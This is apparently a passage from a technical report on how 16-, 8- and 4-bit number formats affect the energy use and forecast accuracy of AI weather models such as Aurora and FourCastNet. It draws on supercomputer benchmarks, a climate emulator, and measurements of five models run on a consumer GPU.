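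The saving comes from the intermediate results, which usually take up most of the memory. Narang and colleagues found that storing them in 16 bits roughly halved total memory use, even with the extra copy of the parameters. When the Aurora team adapted its model to a tenth-of-a-degree grid, a single forecast step nearly filled an 80-gigabyte A100. With intermediate results in fp32, the team would probably have had to split the model across GPUs or recompute even more of them, and both take extra energy.

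### Why weather data need extra care

A weather model handles variables of very different sizes. Sea-level pressure is about 100,000 pascals, while specific humidity high in the atmosphere is a few millionths of a kilogram per kilogram of air. Siegert (2026), in *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models*, measured the effect of rounding ERA5 data to 16 bits in their original units. Every sea-level pressure value was too large for fp16. In bf16, the typical rounding error was 148 pascals for sea-level pressure, about twice the error of a one-day forecast, and 0.57 degrees for temperature near the ground.

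The usual rescaling, which subtracts each variable's average and divides by its standard deviation, avoids most of this rounding error if the software does it in fp32 before rounding. It cut the bf16 error to 1.9 pascals for pressure and 0.03 degrees for temperature.

This works less well for air pollution. Concentrations are tiny over most of the globe and very high near cities and fires, so the standard deviation is a poor guide to their typical size. Bodnar and colleagues changed several things when they adapted Aurora to pollution:

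- They divided each pollutant by half its average global maximum, which puts most values between 0 and 2.
- They gave the network a blend of each value and its logarithm, so that it could respond to low concentrations as well as to spikes.
- They ran everything before and after the backbone, the large central part of the network, in fp32. The backbone stayed in bf16.

The last change was meant to help with very small values. Although bf16 can store extremely small numbers, it can lose them when adding them to much larger ones. Aurora predicts a pollutant by taking its value 12 or 24 hours earlier, adjusting it by a factor, and adding a change. If the adjusted value is 1 and the change is 0.003, fp32 keeps the change but bf16 rounds the sum to 1, just as fp16 loses a small update to a parameter.

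Keeping these parts in fp32 probably takes few extra computing resources. Siegert finds that the encoder and decoder, the parts on either side of the backbone, hold only 1.4% of the parameters in a later version of Aurora. Their share of the computation is likely higher because they handle the full weather map.

Rounding errors can also build up over the steps of a forecast. Siegert compared fp16 and fp32 forecasts from the same trained network. For FourCastNet, the two differed by 4 to 16% of the forecast error after one day and 21 to 40% after ten. The forecasts diverge because the atmosphere is chaotic, and this divergence doesn't by itself mean the fp16 version is less accurate.

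During multi-step training, the gradients can have a similar problem. Suppose a gradient of 0.0001 halves each time it passes back through a forecast step. After 12 steps it is about 0.00000002, which fp16 rounds to zero. A loss-scaling factor that worked for single-step training could then be too small, so a team that uses fp16 should let the software adjust the factor. Aurora avoids this problem both by using bf16 and by sending gradients back through only the last step when it trains on long forecasts.

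Siegert notes that the papers and software documentation for Aurora, GraphCast, AIFS and FourCastNet don't report how much reduced precision lowers forecast skill. These models' good scores show that 16-bit training can produce a good weather model, but not whether an fp32 version would have been better.

### Training in 8 and 4 bits

Chip makers have adopted even shorter number formats, mainly for AI. *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes extensive support on current GPUs for formats of 8 bits or fewer. In Luo and colleagues' tests, fp8 used about half as much energy per operation as fp16.

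An 8-bit number leaves very little room for digits. In e4m3, a common fp8 format, neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are 0.125 apart, so rounding can change a value by about 6%. The range is also narrow. Scaling the loss once for the whole network is therefore no longer enough, and the software has to scale each group of numbers separately. Luo and colleagues describe how Nvidia's Transformer Engine, a software library for networks of the kind used in language models, handles a matrix multiplication:

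1. Find the largest absolute value in the input and use it to set a scale factor.
2. Divide the input by this factor and round it to fp8.
3. Multiply it by the fp8 parameters.
4. Multiply the result by the scale factor and return it in 16 bits.

Other operations, including attention, stayed in 16 bits or more. One very large value can force a scale factor that rounds small values to zero, which could be a serious problem for pollution data.

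The conversions also take time. With square matrices 4,096 numbers wide, the multiplication took 25% of the running time, and fp8 was slower than fp16. At 16,384, the multiplication took 85%, and fp8 was almost twice as fast. For a complete transformer layer, fp8 was faster only at widths above 4,096, and always by less than a factor of two.

Many weather networks are much narrower than that. FourCastNet's patches are 1,024 numbers wide, and Aurora's start at 512 and double at each of two later stages. On this evidence, fp8 could easily slow them down, although newer software may have made the conversions faster. Even if the conversions took no time, doubling the speed of matrix multiplication would shorten a FourCastNet step by less than a fifth, because matrix multiplication takes only 37% of the step. Storing the intermediate results in 8 bits could save more, because it would also halve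 the data for elementwise operations, but it would introduce the large rounding errors of 8-bit numbers into every layer.

A 4-bit number can take at most 16 values, so scaling matters even more. Some chips support "micro-scaled" formats, in which each small block of numbers shares a scale factor, so a single large value harms precision only in its own block. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) measured power on a newer Nvidia chip while it repeated one kind of matrix instruction. The chip drew about 17 watts with 4-bit numbers and 46 with 8-bit ones. If the 4-bit instructions run at least as fast, they use at most 36% as much energy per operation.

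These figures cover only the arithmetic. To save energy over a whole training run, an 8-bit or 4-bit weather model would also have to reach the same accuracy without many more updates. Siegert found that simply converting trained weather models to 8 bits reduces their skill far more than converting them to 16 bits. Training in 8 bits might preserve more skill, because the network can adjust its parameters to the rounding as it learns.

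## Energy measured with and without mixed precision: Frontier and a climate emulator

On Frontier, the supercomputer used to train ORBIT, mixed precision cut the energy use of one benchmark by 79% and of another by 31% (McDaniel, Jantz and colleagues, 2026, *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes*). On Portage, a Hewlett Packard Enterprise cluster with newer AMD chips, the savings were 81% and 27%. Both benchmarks solve large systems of equations rather than train neural networks, and they start from 64-bit numbers, whereas training usually starts from 32-bit ones. They matter here because no developer of a large weather model has published the training energy of the same model in fp32 and in mixed precision.

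### What the benchmarks compute

The first comparison uses High Performance Linpack (HPL), which solves N equations that can each involve all N unknowns. AMD's version, rocHPL, does this in 64-bit arithmetic. It splits the matrix of coefficients into two triangular matrices, which let the computer solve for the unknowns one at a time.

The mixed-precision version, rocHPL-MxP, splits the matrix into triangular matrices in a short format such as fp16, which gives a rough solution. It then calculates in 64 bits how far this solution is from satisfying the equations, uses the same triangular matrices to calculate a correction, and repeats. *HPL-MxP Benchmark* (2025) requires the final answer to reach 64-bit accuracy, so the energy saving doesn't come from accepting a less accurate answer.

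The other benchmark, HPG-MxP, solves sparse systems of equations, in which each equation involves only a few unknowns. Physics-based weather models produce such systems because each grid point interacts directly only with its neighbours. The solver improves a guess over many rounds, multiplying the sparse matrix by a list of numbers in each round. HPG-MxP runs once in 64-bit precision and once in mixed precision.

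| Benchmark | Usual bottleneck | Energy saved on Frontier | Energy saved on Portage |
|---|---|---|---|
| rocHPL-MxP, compared with rocHPL | Arithmetic | 79% | 81% |
| HPG-MxP, mixed compared with 64-bit | Memory | 31% | 27% |

These differences are much larger than the variation between runs. Over 128 runs on 128 Frontier servers, rocHPL averaged 179.9 kilojoules (kJ) per server (standard deviation 2.2) and rocHPL-MxP averaged 38.5 kJ (0.7). In 128 runs on Portage, HPG-MxP averaged 55.2 kJ in 64-bit precision (standard deviation 2.9) and 40.3 kJ in mixed precision (1.9). The figures cover the whole server but not the cooling. All are far less than a training run uses. The largest average, 179.9 kJ, is 0.05 kWh, about what a Frontier server's four GPU cards use in 80 seconds at their limit of 560 watts each.

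### Why dense arithmetic gains more

HPL does about ⅔N³ operations to solve N equations, according to *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (2026). The matrix holds N² numbers, so with 100,000 equations HPL does about 67,000 operations per number. The GPU can fetch a block of numbers once and use it many times, so its speed depends mainly on how fast it multiplies, and it multiplies several times faster in 16 bits than in 64.

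Multiplying by a sparse matrix takes only one multiplication and one addition per stored number. The GPU spends most of its time fetching those numbers from memory, so faster multiplication hardly helps. Shorter numbers do help because there are fewer bytes to fetch. Going from 64 to 32 bits halves the bytes, so it can save at most half the time. The 31% saving on Frontier is smaller, presumably because the solver keeps some of its work in 64 bits and the GPUs must also exchange data.

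Earlier measurements show a similar gap. *Mixed-precision numerics in scientific applications* (2024), a survey, cites energy savings for dense systems of 50% on an Intel processor and 80% on an Nvidia V100. For earthquake simulations and similar programs limited by memory, switching from 64 to 32 bits saved 34 to 38% of the energy.

The 79% saving probably overstates what the number format alone achieved. Ordinary HPL reorders the equations while solving them, to avoid dividing by very small numbers. HPL-MxP uses a matrix designed to need no reordering, which also reduces the amount of work.

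### Shorter runs at similar power

McDaniel and colleagues took readings every few milliseconds, which let them separate the effects of time and power on energy use. The power reading built into Frontier's GPUs is a running average that lags sudden changes by several seconds, so the team instead calculated power from each chip's cumulative energy counter, dividing each increase by the time since the last reading. Sensors outside the chip gave results about 9% higher on Frontier, which is plausible because they measure the electricity before some of it is lost in a voltage conversion.

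During the main computation, rocHPL and rocHPL-MxP drew similar power, but the mixed-precision version finished much sooner. If average power had been exactly the same, a 79% energy saving would mean it ran 4.7 times as fast. On Portage, HPG-MxP also drew slightly less power in mixed precision, which added a little to the saving from the shorter run.

The dense benchmark's power probably stayed level because the GPUs were already at their power limit. In 64-bit arithmetic, rocHPL pushed Frontier's GPUs to 560 watts, and they lowered their clock speed from 1,700 to about 1,240 megahertz to stay there. Operations on shorter numbers take less energy, so a GPU can do more of them per second at the same 560 watts, which shortens the run instead of lowering the power.

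### The partial speed-up rule

Only part of a training run gets faster when the numbers get shorter. Suppose a share *f* of the original running time speeds up by a factor of *s* and the rest stays the same. Then:

**new time ÷ old time = (1 − f) + f/s**

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Energy is time multiplied by average power, so:

**new energy ÷ old energy = [(1 − f) + f/s] × (new power ÷ old power)**

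In *The Energy Consumption of Transformer Fine-Tuning*, Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026) predicts the effect of adding GPUs from the same link between time and energy. When average power changes little, energy use rises and falls with running time.

The next table applies the rule to two weather models that each take 10,000 kWh to train in fp32. The compute-bound model spends 90% of its time on arithmetic that mixed precision speeds up. The data-bound model spends 90% of its time waiting for data, as Pangu-Weather did in the H100 tests by Yu and colleagues. The fivefold speed-up and the 10% rise in power are assumptions.

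| | Compute-bound model | Data-bound model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time that speeds up (*f*) | 90% | 10% |
| Speed-up of that share (*s*) | 5 | 5 |
| New time | 0.10 + 0.18 = 28% | 0.90 + 0.02 = 92% |
| New power | 110% | 100% |
| New energy | 31%, or 3,080 kWh | 92%, or 9,200 kWh |

Even infinitely fast arithmetic would shorten the data-bound model's run by only 10%. A team with such a model should fix the data loading first. Without the time spent waiting for data, the run would take a tenth as long, and mixed precision could then speed up most of what remained.

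The rule assumes that loading and arithmetic happen one after the other. Most training software loads the next example while the GPU works on the current one, so the slower of the two determines how long each step takes. Once loading is slower, faster arithmetic saves no more time. Kieckhefen and colleagues give this as the reason WeatherMixer became only about four times as fast in TF32 on a chip that allows an eightfold speedup.

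On a given grid, emissions from electricity fall by the same percentage as energy use. The share of the hardware's embodied carbon attributed to training falls with running time instead, so for the compute-bound model it would drop to 28% of its original value.

### The starting format changes the answer

The share *f* has to be measured in the run before the change. FourCastNet's published breakdown, in which matrix multiplication takes 37% of a training step, comes from a run that already used fp16, so putting 37% into the rule would give the saving from speeding up multiplication further, not what mixed precision had already saved.

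We can estimate the step time without mixed precision by setting the fp16 step to 1.00 and lengthening each part by the factor that mixed precision presumably saved. On an A100, fp16 multiplication is nominally twice as fast as TF32 and 16 times as fast as ordinary fp32. Elementwise operations take 42% of the step. Their speed depends mostly on memory, so they would take about twice as long with 32-bit data. The remaining 21% stays the same.

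- Starting from TF32: 0.37 × 2 + 0.42 × 2 + 0.21 = 1.79, so mixed precision saved 44% of the time.
- Starting from ordinary fp32: 0.37 × 16 + 0.42 × 2 + 0.21 = 6.97, so it saved 86%.

Both results are rough, because real multiplications rarely speed up by the full nominal factor and FourCastNet may not store all its intermediate values in 16 bits. But the same mixed-precision run can appear to save less than half the time or more than four-fifths, depending on which 32-bit mode it is compared with. A claimed saving "compared with fp32" is hard to interpret unless the developers say whether TF32 was on.

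### When power changes as well

Power draw can change after a switch to lower-precision numbers. The table below gives time, power and energy after the switch as percentages of their original values. Some of these figures are calculated from the other two quantities.

| Test | Switch | Time | Power | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model on an A100 | fp32 to bf16 | 20–25% | 107–113% | 21–28% |
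| Matrix instructions on an A100 | TF32 to fp16 | 50% | 88% | 44% |
| Matrix multiplication on a GB200 | fp32 to nine bf16 multiplications | under 50% | over 140% | about 71% |
| LULESH on ordinary processors, stage 1 | Partly from 64 to 32 bits | 89% | 110% | 98% |
| LULESH on ordinary processors, stage 2 | More of it from 64 to 32 bits | 68% | 109% | 74% |

The first row comes from *EnergAIzer* (2026), which describes a tool for estimating GPU power. The A100 drew 150 watts in fp32 and 160 to 170 in bf16, which ran four to five times as fast. In the second test, from *Benchmarking and Dissecting the Nvidia Hopper GPU Architecture* (2024), power fell from 215 to 189 watts. The GB200 row uses results from *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM*, where higher power offset much of the energy saved by the shorter running time.

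LULESH is a small program that imitates simulations of shock waves. In *Mixed-Precision For Energy Efficient Computations*, Gedik, Schöne and Iakymchuk (2026) converted parts of it to 32 bits in stages and ran each version 32 times on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland. They first converted only the busiest inner routine. The program then had to convert numbers back and forth each time it called that routine, and run time fell by 11% but energy use fell by less than 2%. They then converted the surrounding routine too and moved the number conversions further out, which raised the energy saving to 26%. When they converted still more of the program in a third stage, the energy saving dropped to 11%.

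Neural networks can also lose energy to conversions if they switch often between 16-bit and 32-bit layers. As LULESH's third stage shows, the version with the most low-precision numbers may not use the least energy.

### A climate emulator on four supercomputers

A climate emulator is a statistical imitation of a climate simulation that can produce new, plausible data with little computation. In *Boosting Earth System Model Outputs And Saving PetaBytes in their Storage*, Abdulah, Baker and colleagues (2024) used a very large mixed-precision computation and up to 83 years of ERA5 data to build a surface temperature emulator that contains no neural network.

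The emulator models the temperature at each place as the sum of a long-term trend, regular cycles and random variation. It represents each map of the random variation as a sum of wave patterns on the sphere. *L* levels of detail require *L*² patterns, and the emulator uses an *L*² × *L*² matrix to describe how their strengths vary together. For ERA5's quarter-degree grid, *L* is 720, so the matrix has 518,400 rows.

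To generate new maps, the software needs a Cholesky factorisation, which finds a triangular matrix that gives the original matrix when multiplied by its transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped). Multiplying independent random numbers by this triangular matrix produces values that vary together as the original matrix specifies. The arithmetic for the factorisation grows with the sixth power of *L*, so halving the grid spacing multiplies it by 64.

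This is dense arithmetic, like HPL. Abdulah and colleagues divide the matrix into tiles and choose a number format for each. In the fastest version, tiles in a band along the diagonal use 64 bits and all others use 16. Where possible, the software converts numbers to a shorter format before sending them to another GPU, which reduces network traffic. On 128 servers of Oak Ridge's now-closed Summit supercomputer, this and related changes made the fastest version up to 1.53 times as fast as the team's earlier software.

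On 2,048 Summit servers, the team compared three mixed-precision versions with a purely 64-bit one. The values in the last column were calculated by assuming that all four versions drew equal power.

| Formats | Speed-up | Energy saved at equal power |
|---|---|---|
| 64 and 32 bits | 2.0 | 50% |
| 64, 32 and 16 bits | 3.2 | 69% |
| 64 and 16 bits | 5.2 | 81% |

Summit's V100s are nominally 16 times as fast in 16 bits as in 64. By the partial speed-up rule, a speed-up of only 5.2 would result if 14% of the original running time had stayed the same. The calculated 81% saving is believable because it is close to the savings measured for rocHPL-MxP, but Abdulah and colleagues report no energy readings for any of these runs.

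For the other three supercomputers, they give the speed of the fastest version without a 64-bit run to compare it with.

| Supercomputer | GPUs | Exaflops | Trillion operations per second per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 36,100 MI250X | 0.976 | 27 |
| Alps | 7,744 GH200 | 0.739 | 95 |
| Summit | 18,432 V100 | 0.375 | 20 |
| Leonardo | 4,096 A100 | 0.243 | 59 |

Frontier performed 55 trillion operations per second per GPU on 1,024 servers but only 27 trillion on 9,025. Each operation therefore took about twice as much GPU time at full scale, which probably offset much of the energy saved by using lower-precision numbers.

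The size of the largest Frontier run gives an estimate of its energy use. A Cholesky factorisation takes about n³/3 operations for a matrix with n rows, and this matrix had 27.24 million. At 0.976 exaflops, the factorisation would take 1.9 hours. If each GPU drew between 70% of its rated 500 watts and the 560-watt limit, the GPUs would use 24,000 to 39,000 kWh, or roughly half the estimated training energy of Pangu-Weather. The run used a 3.5-kilometre grid, but the team made the fine data by interpolating ERA5. The run therefore demonstrates speed at that resolution but can't add real weather detail that ERA5 lacks.

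### The storage claim

Abdulah and colleagues expect emulators to save petabytes of storage, because scientists could generate data when they need them instead of keeping every simulation. The team didn't measure this saving. The climate simulations for CMIP6 produced about 28 petabytes of data. The US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) pays about $45 a year to store a terabyte, and at that price storing the CMIP6 data would cost about $1.3 million a year.

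At 3.5 kilometres, the emulator's triangular matrix has about 370 trillion entries and takes up some 740 terabytes in 16 bits. A year of hourly temperature maps on the same grid takes up 1.9 terabytes at four bytes per number, so the matrix is as large as about 390 years of maps. On ERA5's own grid, the matrix is only as large as seven years of maps.

The emulator therefore saves storage only if it replaces a large collection of simulations. That could well happen, as NCAR alone simulated 37,000 years for CMIP6. But the emulator produces only surface temperature, while climate archives hold many variables.

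### Training the same network in both formats

The closest thing to a direct test on a weather model is a small study by Samsi, Jones and Veillette (2020), *Compute, Time and Energy Characterization of Encoder-Decoder Networks*. They trained 13 versions of a U-Net, a common image network, to predict rain over the next hour. The network receives 13 radar images taken five minutes apart and predicts the next 12. They trained each version on V100 GPUs, once in fp32 and once in fp16 mixed precision.

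Mixed precision used less energy in all 13 cases, saving 4.8% to 27.3%, and forecast quality was about the same. The table shows five networks that used the same batch size in both formats. The first number in each name is the number of stages, and the second is the width of the first stage.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Time saved per pass | Energy saved | Implied change in power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
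| U4-32 | 17 | 21% | 14% | +9% |
| U3-256 | 81 | 56% | 7% | +109% |
| U4-128 | 82 | 44% | 11% | +59% |
| U6-32 | 83 | 12% | 27% | −17% |
| U6-64 | 274 | 49% | 13% | +71% |

The energy figures are hard to believe if they are totals for equal amounts of training. For U3-256, power would have had to double even though the GPU was about equally busy, at 96% of the time in fp32 and 94% in mixed precision. In fp32, U4-256 took 15 times as long per pass as U4-32 but reportedly used only 1.5 times as much energy. Even if the GPU drew its full 300 watts when training U4-32, it would have averaged only about 32 watts when training U4-256, while busy 93% of the time.

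Apart from the two U6 networks, the reported energy is almost proportional to how busy the GPU was. That would make sense if the readings covered similar lengths of time instead of the same number of passes through the data. Mixed precision would then have saved about 32% of the energy per pass for U4-32 and 51% for U4-128, rather than the published 14% and 11%. Samsi and colleagues say the readings cover a fixed number of passes, though they also found the U6 results surprising. Their test is good evidence that mixed precision saves energy on such networks, but it doesn't reliably show how much.

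A newer test on a transformer gives a cleaner comparison, though it doesn't involve weather. In *Tu(r)ning AI Green*, Rajput, Saad and Sharma (2025) fine-tuned ModernBERT, a small language model, to find security flaws in computer code. They ran each version three times on one workstation GPU and estimated energy use with the software tool CodeCarbon. Training in fp16 cut total energy use by 20.5%, from 0.512 to 0.407 kWh, and training time by 16.6%, with almost no change in accuracy.

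Savings from different methods were not additive. A compiler that merges operations to avoid unnecessary memory traffic saved 38.4% on its own, and the compiler and fp16 together saved 46.0%. With the compiler already in use, fp16 saved only 12% of what remained. Both methods reduce the time spent moving data, so their savings probably overlap in part. Weather models that already use such a compiler may gain less from mixed precision than a comparison with unoptimised software suggests.

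Mixed precision may also save energy indirectly. In the same experiments, recomputing intermediate results to save memory, as the developers of Aurora and AIFS do, raised energy use by 30.7%. If 16-bit storage frees enough memory for a team to stop recomputing, stopping could save more energy than the faster arithmetic does, though 16-bit storage didn't free enough for Aurora.

Mixed precision may not speed up training or save energy for small networks. *AutoBCI* (2026) compared formats for three networks that interpret brain signals. Mixed precision in bf16 saved memory, but fp32 had the shortest average training time for all three. The paper gives no energy readings for this test, and a slower run would save energy only if power fell by a larger factor than time rose. In tests of language-model inference, *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) found that 8-bit formats used up to 56% more energy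 than bf16 when the GPUs handled only 8 to 16 requests at once.

The European project MAELSTROM came close to filling the gap for weather models. It tested machine-learning applications for weather and climate on different hardware and examined energy, running time, numerical precision and accuracy, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*. Its main published energy result is that the choice of hardware system changed the energy needed by nearly a factor of ten, CORDIS reports.

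Measuring how numerical precision affects the energy used to train a real weather model would take little electricity. In the main phase, training FourCastNet on four A100s took about 1.5 kWh per pass through the data. One pass each in fp32, TF32 and bf16, with the server's energy counters running, would probably take well under 50 kWh. Finding out whether the three versions forecast equally well would take three complete training runs, and for a model the size of Pangu-Weather that could use hundreds of thousands of kilowatt-hours.

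## Five weather models in 16 bits: what compression saves after training

Siegert found in November 2026 that running five trained weather models in 16 bits instead of 32 cut the energy of a ten-day forecast by a factor of 1.4 to 3.7 and changed the global forecast error by at most 1.4%. These savings begin only once a trained model is in use. Aurora would have to run roughly 300,000 ten-day forecasts in 16 bits to save as much energy as its pretraining is estimated to have used.

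### When each method acts

Three common ways to compress a neural network are quantisation, which converts a trained model's numbers to a shorter format; pruning, which removes parts of the network; and distillation, which trains another, usually smaller, network to imitate it. Most compression happens after training, but some methods work during it.

| Method | When it happens | Effect on training energy |
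|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | After training | None |
| Quantisation-aware training | During training | Usually a small increase |
| Pruning | After training | None, unless the network needs retraining |
| Distillation | After training, as another training run | Increase |
| Sparse training | During training | Possible saving |
| Compressed gradients | During training | Possible saving |

In quantisation-aware training, the software rounds the parameters to a short format and converts them back at each step, so that the network learns to tolerate the rounding. This can preserve more accuracy than rounding only after training. However, the conversions add computation, and the main arithmetic usually stays in the longer format.

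The nearest evidence on how much energy pruning saves comes from outside weather forecasting. In *Sustainability of TSFM Deployment and Pretraining*, Luc, Lemonnier and Redko (2026) pruned Chronos-2, a general model for forecasting series such as electricity demand. It has 12 blocks of layers, and they removed the one whose output differed least from its input. This removed 7.9% of the parameters and cut arithmetic, running time and emissions per forecast by 6 to 9%, while accuracy hardly changed. But when they removed six blocks and tested the model on six tasks, its forecasts were far worse than those of a simple seasonal rule. Pruning whole blocks without retraining seems to cut energy use by about the same percentage as it cuts the network, and that percentage has to be small to keep forecasts accurate.

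Pruning can also set individual parameters to zero. An ordinary GPU multiplies by those zeros as it would by any other number, so a network with 90% of its parameters set to zero can use as much energy as before. *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (2025) warns more generally that a compressed network may not use less energy.

### Five models on one consumer GPU

Siegert ran the five models on a single Nvidia RTX 5080, a consumer graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. The models were Aurora, Pangu-Weather, FourCastNet, SFNO and FastNet. FastNet is a one-degree model from Britain's Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute that passes messages over a mesh, as GraphCast does.

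Each model made ten-day forecasts from 52 dates in 2024, one per week, first with its network in fp32 and then in fp16. Both forecasts in each pair started from the same data, so any difference in error came from the number format. The energy figures come from the GPU's power sensor, read every 50 milliseconds, and exclude the rest of the computer. The last column of the table gives the change in global error across five variables and ten lead times.

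| Model | Speed-up | Energy in fp32 (Wh) | Energy in fp16 (Wh) | Energy cut by a factor of | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastNet | 2.8 | 1.07 | 0.29 | 3.7 | −0.5% to +0.25% |
| Pangu-Weather | 2.1 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 2.5 | up to +0.2% |
| FourCastNet | 2.0 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 2.7 | −0.7% to +1.4% |
| SFNO | 1.3 | 1.53 | 1.07 | 1.4 | −0.03% to +0.07% |
| Aurora | 3.5 | 18.27 | 5.50 | 3.3 | −0.16% to +0.48% |

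Most of the energy saving came from the shorter running time. In fp16, the GPU also drew 7 to 27% less power for the four smaller models, but 7% more for Aurora. SFNO gained the least, probably because its conversions between maps and wave patterns stayed in fp32 and its complex-valued parameters needed extra multiplications in 16 bits.

Aurora's large gain is partly due to the GPU's small memory. In fp32 the model doesn't fit in 16 gigabytes, so the software had to copy its parameters from main memory one block at a time during every forecast step. That slowed the fp32 run and probably raised its energy use. On a GPU with enough memory, fp16 would likely save less.

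To make a 1.4% rise in error easier to picture, Siegert also converted the changes into lead time, or how much further ahead an fp32 forecast would have to look to have the same error. Up to day 8, every model lost less than an hour with fp16. At day 10, the largest loss was 1.7 hours. Leading forecast centres have gained about a day of lead time per decade, so even the largest loss equals less than a year of progress.

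Rounding to 16 bits made FourCastNet less accurate in the tropics, where its error in the height of the 500-hectopascal surface rose by 2.8% at day 1 and 12% at day 10. Errors there are small to begin with, so the increase hardly affects the global average, but it could matter to a forecaster in the tropics. The other four models showed no comparable pattern. The spread of an eight-member Aurora ensemble changed by no more than half a percent, so the rounding didn't make its forecasts bunch together.

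### Why the weather map has to stay in 32 bits

These results depend on keeping each model's physical state in fp32. This state is the map of weather values, such as pressure in pascals and temperature in kelvins, that the model passes from one forecast step to the next. Only the network that computes each new state from the previous one can safely run in 16 bits.

The simplest way to convert a model to 16 bits is to change everything with a single command. Aurora's software then rounds the input map to 16 bits before rescaling it. When Siegert converted all of Aurora this way to fp16, which can't store values as large as sea-level pressure, the first six-hour step produced no usable values for any variable.

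The same mistake is harder to notice with bf16, because all the values fit within its range and the model still produces plausible maps. But the model rounds those maps coarsely at each of the 40 steps in a ten-day forecast. Aurora's errors rose by 19 to 167%, compared with at most 25% when the map was in fp32 and the network in bf16. The single command also causes a hard-to-notice failure in SFNO by discarding half of each complex-valued parameter.

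Avoiding all this takes very little memory. The software keeps the map in fp32 and rounds only the rescaled copy that it feeds to the network. For Aurora, the fp32 map takes up about 0.7 gigabytes, or 6% of the memory that the fp16 model needs.

Numbers inside the network could also grow too large for fp16, so Siegert recorded the largest output of every module in all 52 forecasts. Aurora came closest to the fp16 limit of 65,504, with a value of 1,733, about 38 times smaller. A model trained differently could produce larger values, so a team should repeat this check before switching to fp16.

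### Why bf16 did worse than fp16

The wide range of bf16 helps in training but not here, because a finished model has no gradients to calculate and fp16 had enough range for all five models. The lower precision of bf16 still matters, because its rounding steps are eight times as large as those of fp16.

The two formats took almost the same time, memory and energy, but bf16 was less accurate overall for every model. The next table shows the change in error for five-day forecasts of temperature near the ground, where the differences are large. The 16-bit columns cover all 52 dates, and the columns for three 8-bit versions cover 13 of them.

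| Model | fp16 | bf16 | Parameters in int8 | Parameters in fp8 | Parameters and inputs in int8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastNet | −0.2% | +0.8% | +380% | +101% | +460% |
| Pangu-Weather | +0.1% | 0.0% | +3.4% | +25% | +115% |
| FourCastNet | +0.5% | +20% | +6.8% | +49% | +11% |
| SFNO | 0.0% | +1.0% | +14% | +17% | +147% |
| Aurora | +0.2% | +25% | +2.5% | +10% | +5.8% |

Aurora's 25% is surprising because Microsoft trained it mostly in bf16. But Siegert discarded the fp32 master copy of the parameters and ran the whole network in bf16, which is harsher than any conditions used in training. So a model trained mostly in bf16 won't necessarily run well entirely in bf16.

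For Aurora and FourCastNet, most of the accuracy lost with bf16 seems to come from rounding intermediate results, although the tests behind this comparison used different numbers of dates. Both models had lower errors in the table with int8 parameters than with bf16, even though int8 parameters are no more precise. The network still calculated in fp16 in the int8 test, whereas the bf16 test rounded both the parameters and the result of every layer to bf16. Very coarse parameters can still do harm, since fp8 parameters raised FourCastNet's error by 49%.

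This is a problem on Google's TPUs, which multiply matrices in bf16. Siegert suggests keeping the most sensitive layers in fp32. In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, these are mostly in the first and last parts of the network, and in FastNet they are mostly in the last part. In FourCastNet, layers throughout the network are sensitive, so this may not work there.

### Eight bits and fewer

The int8 format stores whole numbers from −127 to 127 and multiplies them by a scale factor that a group of parameters shares. The largest parameter in the group sets the scale. If it is 7.5, one step is 7.5 / 127 = 0.059, so a parameter of 0.1 becomes 0.118 and one of 0.02 becomes zero.

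FastNet had this problem. Its first layer takes 86 inputs, and the parameters for one of them are about 75 times as large as those for a typical input. These large parameters set the scale for most groups, so about a third of the layer's parameters became zero. The fp8 format has finer steps for smaller numbers, so it kept those parameters from becoming zero and did less damage. Giving each small block of parameters its own scale might fix the problem, but Siegert didn't test this.

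It is also unclear whether 8 bits would save any energy. The 8-bit columns come from a simulation that reproduces the rounding but not the speed. When Siegert tried real 8-bit software on Aurora, it was either slower than bf16 or ran out of memory.

Bhattacharya, Bhattacharya and Jablonowski (2026), in *Post-Training Quantization of Autoregressive Weather Models*, reduced precision to 4 and 2 bits. They tested FourCastNet and DLWP, an older and coarser weather model, on V100 and A100 GPUs. FourCastNet's forecasts stayed useful for the full 60 hours of the test with 8-bit parameters but not with 2-bit parameters, which also produced maps with repeating patterns that came from the network's structure. Methods first developed for language models, which adjust the quantization scales to the data, did better than simple rounding.

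Quantisation gave no measured speed gain. Most of the quantised versions took slightly longer than fp32, power hardly changed, and memory use stayed the same. The test software rounds each number to a value that an integer format allows, but then stores and multiplies it as an ordinary 32-bit number. The rounding adds work, and the GPU's faster integer circuits go unused. The test therefore provides evidence about accuracy, but not about how much energy real integer arithmetic would save.

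Bhattacharya and colleagues concluded that the number of bits matters more for parameters than for intermediate results. That fits FourCastNet in the table above, where also rounding the inputs to each layer raised the error only from 6.8% to 11%. It doesn't fit Pangu-Weather or SFNO, where rounding the inputs caused most of the error. Bhattacharya's team also tested the two unequally, cutting parameters to as few as 2 bits but never cutting intermediate results below 8.

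A 60-hour test can also miss failures that appear later. Siegert found that FourCastNet with both parameters and inputs in int8 became unstable by day 10, when its error in the height of the 500-hectopascal surface was 19 times the fp32 error.

### How many forecasts it takes to match Aurora's pretraining

Aurora is the best case for a break-even calculation because its forecasts use by far the most energy and fp16 saves the most energy per forecast. Its pretraining used an estimated 3,763 kWh.

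Saving per ten-day forecast: 18.27 Wh − 5.50 Wh = 12.77 Wh

Forecasts needed: 3,763,000 Wh / 12.77 Wh = about 295,000

A centre that makes one forecast every six hours runs 1,460 a year, so it would need about 200 years. A centre that runs a 50-member ensemble every six hours makes 73,000 forecasts a year and would need four years.

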